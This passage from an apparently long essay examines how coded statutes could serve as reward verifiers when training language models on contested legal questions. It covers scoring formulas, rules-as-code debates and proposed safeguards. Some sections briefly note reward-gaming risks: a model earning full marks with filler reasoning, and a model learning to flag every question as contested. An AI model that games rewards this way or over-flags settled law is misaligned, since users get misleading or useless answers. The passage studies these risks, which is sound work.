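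A more direct approach gives the verifier a list of acceptable readings and passes any answer that matches at least one of them. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes such a check for translating ordinary sentences into logic. The check certifies a translation if it is logically equivalent to at least one admissible interpretation of the sentence. It returns "NotDerivable" if a complete search finds no match, and "Abstain" if the result is inconclusive.

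For the rule about students and apprentices under 25, such a check could certify both versions of the code. The foreign account dispute would be harder because it depends on what Congress meant by a violation. A lawyer would have to supply the two readings, and the check is sound only if every reading on the list is admissible.

If this rule were the only reward, it would discourage flagging more than an ordinary gold answer does. In the earlier New York example, all seven responses that give a single figure would now pass, and the advantage of the one response that flags would fall from −1.29 to −2.65.

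The reward therefore has to give credit for naming the split. One simple formula, in which *N* is the set of readings that a response names and *D* is the set of defensible ones, is

$$\text{reward} = \frac{|N \cap D|}{|N \cup D|}$$

The top counts readings that are in both sets, and the bottom counts readings that are in either. For New York, it gives:

| Response | June 2022, both defensible | June 2023, per report only |
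|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| $2.72 million | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both, with the reading behind each | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Both, plus an invented third reading | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| "Lawyers disagree", with no readings | 0 | 0 |

In the June 2022 group, the flag now gets +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. The formula also stops a model from earning full marks by listing every reading it can generate.

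A program can check the figures and perhaps the names of the courts, but it can't easily check whether the explanation of each reading is right. New readings are a worse problem. A list of tests for a "limited partner" written in July 2026 would probably have omitted the one that the Fifth Circuit adopted that August, and a model that proposed that test in July would have lost reward.

### Scoring a 60/40 division

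A trainer could also ask the model for the probability of each reading and compare those probabilities with how courts or experts have divided. In RLCR, a model reports only its confidence in its own answer, while here it would also give a probability for the other reading.

Take again a provision on which courts have divided 60/40 in favour of reading A over reading B. For each training question, the trainer draws one of these rulings at random and applies the Brier penalty. If the model gives A a probability *q*, its average penalty is

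$$0.6(1-q)^2 + 0.4q^2 = (q-0.6)^2 + 0.24$$

| Stated probability of A | Penalty if the ruling adopts A | Penalty if it adopts B | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The model again does best by stating 60%, but it loses only 0.01 by stating 50%, so the reward prevents overconfidence much better than it teaches the exact division. The trainer can remove the noise from drawing single rulings by using (*q* − 0.6)² as the penalty.

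The target is hard to choose for the penalty in June 2022. Appeals courts had split one to one, which suggests 50%, and a third ruling would have moved the figure to 67% or 33%. The target also depends on which court the model is predicting, since trial judges in Texas had to follow the Fifth Circuit.

Asking lawyers gives a larger sample than counting rulings, but if 60% of qualified lawyers favour A and the trainer asks five at random, nearly one panel in three will have a majority for B. A split among experts also doesn't measure how doubtful each of them is. Farnsworth and colleagues pointed out that judges who are each certain can still disagree. A response of "60% per report" also leaves out the arguments, which a taxpayer's lawyer would need more than the number.

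### Leaving the vague term open

Heydari and Leowald's example from constitutional law takes the contested judgement out of the verifier. The Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate commerce between the states, including activities that substantially affect it. For those activities, they use five factors from *United States v. Lopez* (1995):

- whether the activity is economic
- whether the statute ties the conduct to movement between states
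- whether Congress made findings about the effect on commerce
- whether the causal link is too remote
- whether the states traditionally regulate the area

For each factor, the analysis must include an entry of "supports", "opposes" or "neutral" and a written justification. The kernel checks that all five entries are present, in the right order and consistent. It can't determine whether growing a plant at home is an economic activity. In the published example, the language model makes that judgement and a lawyer may contest it, but a designer could require a person to make it instead.

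In Bittner, the form might require the statute's text, the neighbouring clauses on wilful violations, the agency's guidance and any precedent. Someone would then enter 5 or 272 as the number of violations, and the program would multiply by $10,000. The government's argument and Bittner's would both pass. If every response in a group passes, GRPO changes nothing, so this reward doesn't push the model towards either reading. But it gives full marks for a complete form with empty reasoning, such as five "neutral" entries with a sentence of filler each. A required field for the strongest competing reading would at least encourage the model to flag that reading.

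The structure can itself favor one reading of the law. In Heydari and Leowald's version, if the activity isn't economic, the regulation fails whatever the other factors show. If the statute's tie to interstate movement "supports" the regulation, the analysis should have ended under another heading. A lawyer who argued that strong congressional findings outweigh the lack of economic activity would therefore fail the check, even though her argument would be about the law rather than the form of the analysis.

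*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes L4L, a system for Chinese criminal cases that also separates checking from judgement. One language model is instructed to maximise the chance of conviction and another the chance of acquittal. Each extracts facts from the case and proposes statutes. A solver, which checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, rejects statutes that don't fit the facts. Another model then writes the verdict, using similar cases and official interpretations.

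Chen and colleagues report that when several clauses of a statute fit, the solver lists them all and leaves the choice to a later step. But the procedure they print sorts the clauses from most to least severe and stops at the first that fits. It would give a New York taxpayer with Bittner's facts a penalty of $2.72 million, without ever reaching the $50,000 penalty.

L4L is also better suited to disputes about facts than to disputes about law. In its worked example, about a man who sold MDMA, the prosecution model calls him an organiser and the defence model calls him an intermediary, but both rely on the same coded statute. Chen and colleagues tested their coded statutes on decided cases and repaired them when the results differed too much from the courts'. Both models also recorded 6 grams of the drug where the case summary gives 10, which the solver had no way to notice. (Both amounts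 are below the 20-gram threshold, so the error made no difference to that check.)

### Comparing several independent translations

Several programs written separately might expose an ambiguity that a single program can hide. Heydari and Leowald cite *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that comparing redundant translations can achieve 99% soundness. An, Bayless and colleagues describe the system in a later version of that paper. It is a public service from Amazon Web Services that checks chatbot answers against a company's written policies.

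The service first translates the policy into logical rules, which experts can review. When a chatbot gives an answer, several language models translate it separately, and a solver tests whether the translations agree. By default, all must agree. If they don't, the service returns "TranslationAmbiguous" with two competing translations and a situation that fits one but not the other. This is a good format for a flag because a user can see from the example what the disagreement is about.

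*Soundness* here is 100% minus wrong approvals as a share of all decisions, so a service that approved nothing would score 100%. On one test set, the results were:

| | One translation | Three that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Wrong approvals, out of 558 answers that were not valid | 27 | 10 |
| Correct approvals, out of 1,131 valid answers | 317 | 169 |

Requiring agreement prevented 17 wrong approvals and 148 correct ones. That tradeoff may suit an airline worried about promising refunds, but it would be a wasteful way to train a model, because most valid answers would go unrewarded.

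The service also has several models translate the chatbot's answer, but it translates the policy only once. If that one translation counted accounts, it would reject "$50,000" for Bittner no matter how many models translated the answer. To detect the dispute, a trainer would have to translate the penalty statute several times. The solver could then produce a simple case where the programs give different results, such as a single report that omits two accounts, for which the maximum penalty would be $10,000 in one program and $20,000 in the other.

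Even then, the models may share a reading. If each of three models independently chose the per-report reading 90% of the time, all three would choose it in about 73% of attempts, and models with similar training are not independent. Rewarding agreement would make this worse by teaching models to adopt whichever reading is most common. It is safer to use the comparison to find questions for a lawyer than to include it in the reward.

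A similar test needs only one model. In Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett's *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, the system translates a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. The researchers tried it on the Texas transport code and the Texas parks and wildlife code. The test can catch a condition lost in translation, but a per-account program would still be per-account after the round trip and would pass. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) acknowledges the underlying limit, that an ambiguous sentence may not correspond to any single formal statement.

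### Required, forbidden or free

Precedent can tell a verifier when a court still has a choice. John Horty, developing a proposal by Grant Lamond, models a body of precedent as a ranking of reasons. In Heydari and Leowald's account of the model, a court has held that a moped is a vehicle under the rule for the park. It decided that the danger from a fast, motor-powered machine outweighs the fact that people ride it for recreation. That ranking then governs later cases:

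| New case | Reasons present | The court is |
|---|---|---|
| Motorised scooter | Dangerous speed, recreation | Required to call it a vehicle |
| Child's tricycle | Recreation only | Forbidden to call it a vehicle |
| Ambulance | Emergency use, which no precedent has weighed | Free to decide either way |

The reward could depend on whether a court must give a particular answer. If it must, the verifier would accept only that answer. If the court is free to choose, the verifier would accept either answer and give extra credit for explaining that the question is open. This would give the verifier a legal basis for distinguishing settled questions from open ones, which a count of disagreeing experts doesn't provide.

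In June 2022, the main reason for applying the penalty per report was that the law requires one report a year. The main reason for applying it per account was that Congress had tied other parts of the penalty scheme to individual accounts. The Ninth Circuit had in effect ranked the first reason higher, and the Fifth Circuit the second. Trial courts in California and Texas therefore had to follow opposite rankings, while a court in New York could follow either. If a coder put both rulings into one national ranking, each reason would outrank the other. Heydari and Leowald point out that a solver can search for such inconsistencies, so the same check could detect circuit splits.

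They also use Horty's model to support their argument that precedent settles more of the law over time. The penalty cases complicate this argument, because new precedents in 2021 bound the trial courts in two circuits but also created a national conflict.

The model's main weakness as a verifier is that someone has to extract the reasons from each opinion. Judges often give several, and lawyers argue about which one was decisive. The ranking also describes what binds lower courts and doesn't predict what the Supreme Court will do. Heydari and Leowald themselves use rules rather than ranked reasons as the basic units of their system, because they expect rules to suit training better.

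### Built tools and proposed rewards

Most of the components exist, but the legal rewards do not:

| Design | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Catala's conflicts and gaps | The language and a test generator | Rewarding a model for a correct conflict |
| Parallel readings | Two readings of section 121; an analysis of date rounding | Adding courts and dates |
| Any defensible reading | A check for sentences translated into logic | A legal list of readings, with credit for naming the split |
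| Probabilities | Calibration rewards for questions with one answer | Scoring against divided courts or experts |
| Structural checks | L4L, for Chinese criminal cases | Heydari and Leowald's kernel |
| Several translations | The Amazon service, for chatbot answers | Translating the statute itself several times |
| Ranked reasons | Horty's theory | A verifier based on it |

Combining parallel readings with credit for identifying the split would be the easiest to try, because it needs only ordinary code and a list of rulings. Horty's model would take the most legal work.

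### Would a model flag everything?

If a model earns reward for flagging contested questions, it may learn to flag every question. The many false reports of missing facts in Sadowski and Chudziak's study suggest that this danger is real. A user who sees a warning on every answer will soon ignore it.

The usual reply is to include controls, questions about settled law on which a flag loses reward. With the formula for naming readings, a model that can't tell the two kinds apart would earn these averages:

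| Contested share of the training set | Always names both readings | Always gives one defensible reading |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.95 |

Controls work, but with too many of them a model can score well without ever flagging a dispute. Most everyday tax questions are settled, so a model that never flagged anything would score 0.95 on a training set that copied everyday practice. With equal numbers of settled and disputed questions, the model can score above 0.75 only by learning to recognise a dispute.

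The controls should also resemble the contested questions, or the model may learn to flag anything about foreign accounts. A trainer could ask about Bittner's facts as of June 2022 and again as of June 2023, after the Supreme Court had ruled. Another control could involve a taxpayer who left one account off one report, where the dispute exists but doesn't affect the result. No one has tested how well a model would learn the difference.

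### Deciding what goes on the list

All of these designs still depend on a person's judgement about which readings are serious. Lawsky (2026), in *Limiting Inconsistencies in Legal Languages*, argues that Congress, the courts and agencies should resolve inconsistencies in the law, and that code should follow their resolution. Marks (2026), reviewing the article in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, explains that where none of them has resolved an inconsistency, the code should flag it, because the coder usually has no legal authority to choose.

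This is a good rule for a coder who has noticed an inconsistency, but the coder also influences the model by choosing which questions to list as contested. If the coder leaves out a serious dispute, the model learns one reading as settled law, and if the coder includes a fringe theory, such as the claim that wages are not income, the model learns to present that theory as respectable.

Published criteria would limit this discretion. They would also have given different dates for when the penalty question became contested:

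| Criterion | Bittner's question goes on the list | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Any court has rejected the agency's reading | 2020 | One unusual ruling is enough |
| Two appeals courts conflict | November 2021 | Misses disputes that have not reached a second appeals court |
| The Supreme Court has agreed to hear the case | June 2022 | Covers very few questions |

A trainer could combine these criteria, for instance by asking the model to mention a single contrary ruling briefly and to explain an appeals court conflict in full. The criteria must also cover regulations, as Section 121 shows. The statute's text is still inconsistent, but a Treasury regulation now requires the separate calculation. Marks notes that this usually favours taxpayers, so few people would have legal standing to challenge it. A court may never confirm the regulation, but a couple selling their home can rely on it,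 and a long warning about the joint cap would help them little.

Criteria for listing a question still need interpretation. In October 2026, practitioners disagreed about whether the Second and Fifth Circuits had split over limited partners, so the criterion "two appeals courts conflict" would not have settled whether to list that question. If the developer published each decision to include or reject a question, with its date, sources and reason, a tax lawyer could at least find the decision and dispute it before the next training run.

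## Arguments over who should write and control the encoding

People were arguing about who should decide which readings go into an encoding before anyone used one to train a language model. The argument comes from *rules as code*, a movement of officials, drafters, lawyers and programmers who want machine-readable law alongside the ordinary text. Their proposals are mostly meant for benefits calculators and compliance software, so they need some adjusting before they apply to a training reward.

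### An official version from the government

A bank, a payroll firm and a benefits office may each pay someone to code the same section of a statute, and each can make different mistakes. The OECD's *Cracking the Code* (2020), by James Mohun and Alex Roberts, proposes that governments publish an official coded version of some rules for everyone's software to use. The OECD expects this to help people apply the rules more consistently and to spare companies much of the work of interpreting them. It also argues that when companies write rules into many separate systems, the reasons for their original choices can be lost.

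An official encoding does make programs more consistent, but it does so by making them all follow the government's reading. If the IRS had published one in 2022 that followed its position in court, tax programs across the country could all have wrongly charged Bittner a penalty for every account. Separate coders at least make different mistakes, and those differences can alert someone to a problem.

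Some governments already run their own encodings. Diver describes how the Dutch tax authority writes tax rules in RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch that a computer can execute, and uses them in its internal systems and on its website. The language is meant to produce rules that are "only interpretable in one way". That suits a table of rates, but when a term is disputed, the system has a single interpretation only because an official chose it. Diver also cites a Child Poverty Action Group study of Universal Credit, a British benefit, which found that the software's interpretation departed from the legislation and that the design left staff no room for fair workarounds, such as letting people claim early.

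### Writing the text and the code together

In 2018 a New Zealand government project called Better Rules spent three weeks trying to code two statutes, one on rebates for local property taxes and one on holidays. The OECD reports that the project showed that coding rules is technically feasible. But the team found it difficult when the policy and legislation had not been developed with code in mind. One response is for drafters to write the text and the code at the same time. Advocates disagree about whether to do this or to code existing law, according to gauntlet173's *10 Questions and Answers about Rules as Code*.

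The fare rule for "students and apprentices under 25" shows the appeal of having drafters write the encoding. A drafter encoding the rule would notice that the age limit might or might not apply to students, and could ask the minister whether a student of 30 should pay half fare. Parliament could then vote on a clear sentence, and no coder would have to choose between the two readings.

Drafters in Jersey, an island with its own legislature, have tried a limited version. Matthew Waddington, who leads the project, describes it in *The Loophole* (2023), the journal of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel. In his invented example, a commercial operator must not sell alcohol if one of its managers has an unspent fraud conviction or is under a banning order. The coded version records that either fact is enough, and that the definition of a commercial operator excludes public houses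 and hotels. It doesn't define "public house", so a person still has to decide what counts as one.

In *Computer-Readable Legislation Project* (2026), Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office describes a free web tool that turns such a draft into a map of its conditions. The drafter or policy officer clicks on each condition to say whether someone meets it, and the map shows whether the legal effect follows. Drafters can't use the tool for confidential drafts because the site is public, but they do use a related tool that links defined terms to their definitions. The project's dedicated funding ended in 2025, and it now relies partly on volunteers.

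Jersey's method avoids most disputes over who has authority to interpret the law because the code contains so little interpretation. For the same reason, it would supply few gold answers by itself. Writing text and code together also can't help with statutes already in force, such as the one exempting a "limited partner", unless the legislature amends them. Legislators sometimes leave a word vague on purpose because they can't agree on anything more precise, and a drafter who removes that vagueness settles a question they chose to leave open.

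### Code as a fallible interpretation

If the text and the code conflict, one has to prevail. Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office says in *What are the sorts of things people mean* that only a minority of the movement want code to be the official source of law.

Jeffrey Barnes, an Australian scholar of statutory interpretation, considers three possible statuses for coded law in *Comments on Cracking The Code* (Barnes, Casanovas and colleagues, 2020). He thinks one of them, authoritative code, is unworkable. In Australia, a law that stopped the courts from deciding its meaning for themselves would breach the separation of powers. Even if such a law were constitutional, someone would still have to interpret the code when it contained a programming error or seemed to conflict with another section.

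Code could instead be official but not binding, like the worked examples that drafters put in some statutes. An example gives the answer for stated facts, and if it conflicts with the rule, the rule prevails. Barnes adds that a court could attribute the code's answer to Parliament only if ordinary members could follow the analysis. Code written after an Act had passed would not help a court to interpret that Act. Barnes more readily accepts code as an aid for officials doing routine work, though he thinks it would be misleading to call it "official".

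Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes (a different Barnes) reached a similar position in *Legislation as Code for New Zealand*, which the New Zealand Law Foundation summarises in *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021). They warn that enacting code as legislation would undermine judges' role and give the executive too much power. They support coded models that remain subordinate to the written law, and want Parliament to give more guidance on how to assess whether an automated system interprets the law reliably.

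Diver, in a study for the COHUBICOL research project, argues that code should never have legal effect. Suppose Parliament enacts a program and a court finds a gap in it. The judge writes a judgment in ordinary language, and someone then has to turn it into code. Unless judges do this themselves, that person probably works for the executive, so the executive interprets the ruling that was supposed to control it. Diver doesn't think keeping a "human in the loop" solves this, because whoever writes the rules also decides where the human may intervene.

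The Conversation's *CSIRO wants our laws turned into computer code* goes further, arguing that every law needs interpretation, even an instruction to drive only on the left, since a driver might have to swerve right to avoid a child. A program that applies the tax brackets correctly to millions of ordinary returns is still useful even though people can imagine such exceptions to almost any rule, and those exceptions don't make a result like Alice's $5,527 doubtful.

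Treating code as fallible determines which version prevails in court, but most people who use a benefits calculator never go to court. Diver quotes the legal scholar Andrew Le Sueur, who concludes that "we should treat 'the app'" as the law and bring it under democratic control. Le Sueur is describing how automated decisions affect people, so his view is compatible with Jeffrey Barnes's account of what binds a judge.

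### Does law need readers who can argue with it?

Crawford's *Rules as code, the rule of law* summarises the rule-of-law critique of rules as code made by Jeremy Waldron, Mireille Hildebrandt and Diver. They value legislation written in ordinary language because its readers have to use their own judgement, which respects them as moral agents and lets them adapt a rule to circumstances its drafters didn't foresee. Code, they argue, may encourage people to apply the law mechanically, without asking what it requires of them.

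Lisa Burton Crawford, an Australian constitutional lawyer, takes this seriously but cautiously defends rules as code. She answers that hardly anyone still reads legislation this way, because there is too much of it and it is too complicated. People already learn about the law from government websites and calculators. She and Janina Boughey found tens of automated systems in Australia and the United Kingdom that give people information about their own legal position.

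Users are likely to treat that information as the law, although a court may disagree with it. Most of the systems carry a disclaimer, but Crawford points out that the information is much less useful if people believe the disclaimer. A government could promise to honour the information its system gives, as Australia and the United Kingdom do with some tax rulings. She doubts that this would work for every system, and it would depart from the principle that the executive is subject to legislation as the courts interpret it. She prefers legislation that coders can translate accurately without making significant interpretive choices.

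Diver worries that legislators who write for the computer may neglect policies that don't fit into code. Crawford is probably right about how people learn the law today, but her solution requires the legislature to act, and until it does, a coder facing an ambiguous old statute still has the same choice.

### Who sits on the team, and how many teams

Many people who disagree about the status of code agree that lawyers and programmers should write it together. The Better Rules team included drafters, policy specialists, service designers and software developers. Catala's designers intended a programmer and a legal expert to work side by side, with the code directly next to the legal text.

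The bankruptcy experiment only partly supports this. The law students recognised that "undue hardship" was ambiguous, but most of their teams still coded too harsh a test. A lawyer who represents debtors might have objected to using the poverty line. Barraclough and his co-authors would include such people through a "sandbox", where government, companies, academics and civil society groups build coded models in public. Two years later, *Digital Legal Systems Lab* (2023) was still only a proposal for a shared space of this kind in New Zealand.

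If every encoding is an interpretation, there is also a case for keeping several. Researchers found both the second reading of section 121 and the $400,000 error by comparing separate programs, although the OECD regards separate encodings as duplicated work.

Competing encodings have drawbacks besides the extra work. A company could choose the one that suits its business, and most customers would never know that others existed. Programs that copy the same agency instructions are also not independent. Several encodings are therefore most useful to someone who compares them and publishes the differences, but nobody has an obvious commercial reason to do this.

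### Standards borrowed from legal translation

Another proposal takes its standards from legal translation, where people have long argued about what a translator should be faithful to. Swiss federal statutes exist in German, French and Italian, and each version counts as an original. When Rossel translated the Swiss Civil Code into French in 1907, he aimed for natural language that French speakers would understand, and critics attacked him for departing from the German wording.

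Applied to code, three standards of fidelity give different programs. Here is how each might handle "undue hardship" for a debtor in Texas, where the *Brunner* test binds the courts:

| Faithful to | Treatment of "undue hardship" | Effect as a source of gold answers |
|---|---|---|
| The text | The user enters yes or no | No answer until someone makes that judgement |
| The legal instrument | The *Brunner* test, with its vague parts marked for a person to decide | Close to what a Texas court would ask |
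| The function | Whatever suits the client, such as a strict limit that avoids false hope | The model learns the client's caution as law |

Fidelity to the legal instrument resembles the legal alignment that Witt and colleagues recommend, and it requires a coder with legal training. Fidelity to function is a sensible standard for a company that wants to stay well within the law. It becomes a problem when a trainer uses that company's program to teach a general model what the law is.

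These standards would make it easier to say what a program is for, and a developer could state its choice in one sentence. They can't settle a contested question, because in 2022 coders of the per-report reading and coders of the per-account reading could both have claimed to be faithful to the legal instrument. The comparison with translation is also limited, because a Swiss translation has authority only once the state adopts it as an official version of the statute, and few programs have that status.

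### When the encoding is a reward

These proposals mostly assume that people can inspect the code, or at least use the program that runs it. Users of a trained model can do neither if the developer keeps the verifier private.

Jeffrey Barnes's comparison with statutory examples extends to gold answers, since both give an answer for stated facts. But a court follows the rule when an example conflicts with it, while training rewards the model for matching the gold answer even when the model reads the rule differently.

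One encoding can also shape many products. Suppose a company trains a model on it, and ten other firms build tax and benefits tools on that model. Someone who consults three of the tools may get the same reading three times and mistake this for independent agreement. The tools would have the consistency the OECD describes, but no government would have published anything, and no one outside the company would know whose reading it was.

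Users also receive advice rather than a rule. Diver reports that Waddington distinguishes between asking what an Act says and asking what it means for someone's rights. People usually ask a chatbot the second question. A program that answers only the first can leave "public house" undefined, but users will normally expect a chatbot to say whether their bar is one.

These concerns have good replies. A model's advice does not bind courts, and *Loper Bright* gives a private coder no more interpretive authority than it gives an agency. Users can consult another model, a lawyer or the agency itself. The legal system has also survived human lawyers learning from treatises that take sides.

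The comparison with treatises is the most persuasive of these, though a treatise has a named author and usually cites the cases on both sides, and a rival author can attack a particular page. Kelsen objected to presenting one permissible meaning as legal science, and an unpublished gold answer is closer to that. Publishing the encoding and its sources would remove much of the difference from a treatise.

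Second opinions protect users less reliably. Crawford notes that few people would pay a lawyer for every legal question, because such questions are frequent and often minor. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results suggest that another model may share the first one's reading. A user also needs some reason to doubt the first answer before looking for another.

### Four safeguards and their records

A public register could list each interpretive choice in a verifier. For the foreign account penalty, an entry might look like this, with an invented number of training questions:

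```
Date:              30 June 2022
Question:          is each report or each account one violation?
Reading coded:     each report
Support:           Ninth Circuit, 2021; IRS notices and instructions
Against:           Fifth Circuit, 2021; IRS position in court
Gold answers:      412 questions
Review:            when the Supreme Court rules
```

People have tried parts of this and of three other safeguards, mostly outside model training:

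| Safeguard | Closest thing people have tried | What seems untried for a legal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public register of choices | The Australian compliance team's working table of unclear clauses | A public list covering a whole verifier |
| Named source for each gold answer | Catala code beside the statute; agency decisions as the source in DeonticBench | The authorities for and against each disputed answer |
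| Outside challenge | Researchers' report of the missing exception in OpenFisca, which its maintainers fixed | A set procedure with an independent person to decide |
| Duty to update after rulings | The Dutch tax authority's updates to its coded rules for annual budgets | A deadline that binds the developer |

The register would probably bring the most benefit for the least money, since coders often have to discuss these choices anyway. But coders can record only the choices they notice, so the bankruptcy teams without a law student would have left out "undue hardship." Companies may also refuse to publish a list that shows competitors how they built their training data.

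Naming a source is simpler but can falsely reassure readers. "Instructions to the partnership return" is an accurate citation for the IRS's old definition of a limited partner, but a reader who saw only that citation might assume the definition was law. An entry therefore needs to give the source's legal weight and where it applies.

An outside challenge works well when the error is plain, as it was with OpenFisca. On a contested question, someone has to decide whether the encoding should include the challenger's reading, and a developer who decides alone is still judging its own encoding. A small panel of tax lawyers who act for both taxpayers and the government could hear such challenges. It would have no legal authority either, but it could publish its reasons.

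A duty to update coded rules would address the risk that they are, in Diver's words, "never listening" when the law changes. The developer would still have to do some interpretation. After *K Alain*, for instance, a developer would have had to choose a meaning for "significant role" and add that choice to the register.

None of these safeguards establishes who pays when the encoding is wrong. Louis de Koker, in the collection by Barnes and colleagues, proposes that before anyone codes a rule, a public impact assessment should cover liability and the cost of correcting mistakes. He would like the agency to formally accept responsibility for coding errors.

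His warning draws on a case involving the Australian Taxation Office. In December 2014, the office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a computer-generated letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, which it said included interest. He paid on time, and the office then claimed about A$335,000 more in interest. The official responsible had entered details into a template and had not read the letter before it was sent. A majority of the Federal Court accepted that the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt, but held that the office had made no decision to waive the interest because no official had reached that conclusion. A taxpayer who relied on a private company's model would have an even weaker claim against the tax office and would have to seek redress from the company, whose terms of use may well disclaim responsibility.
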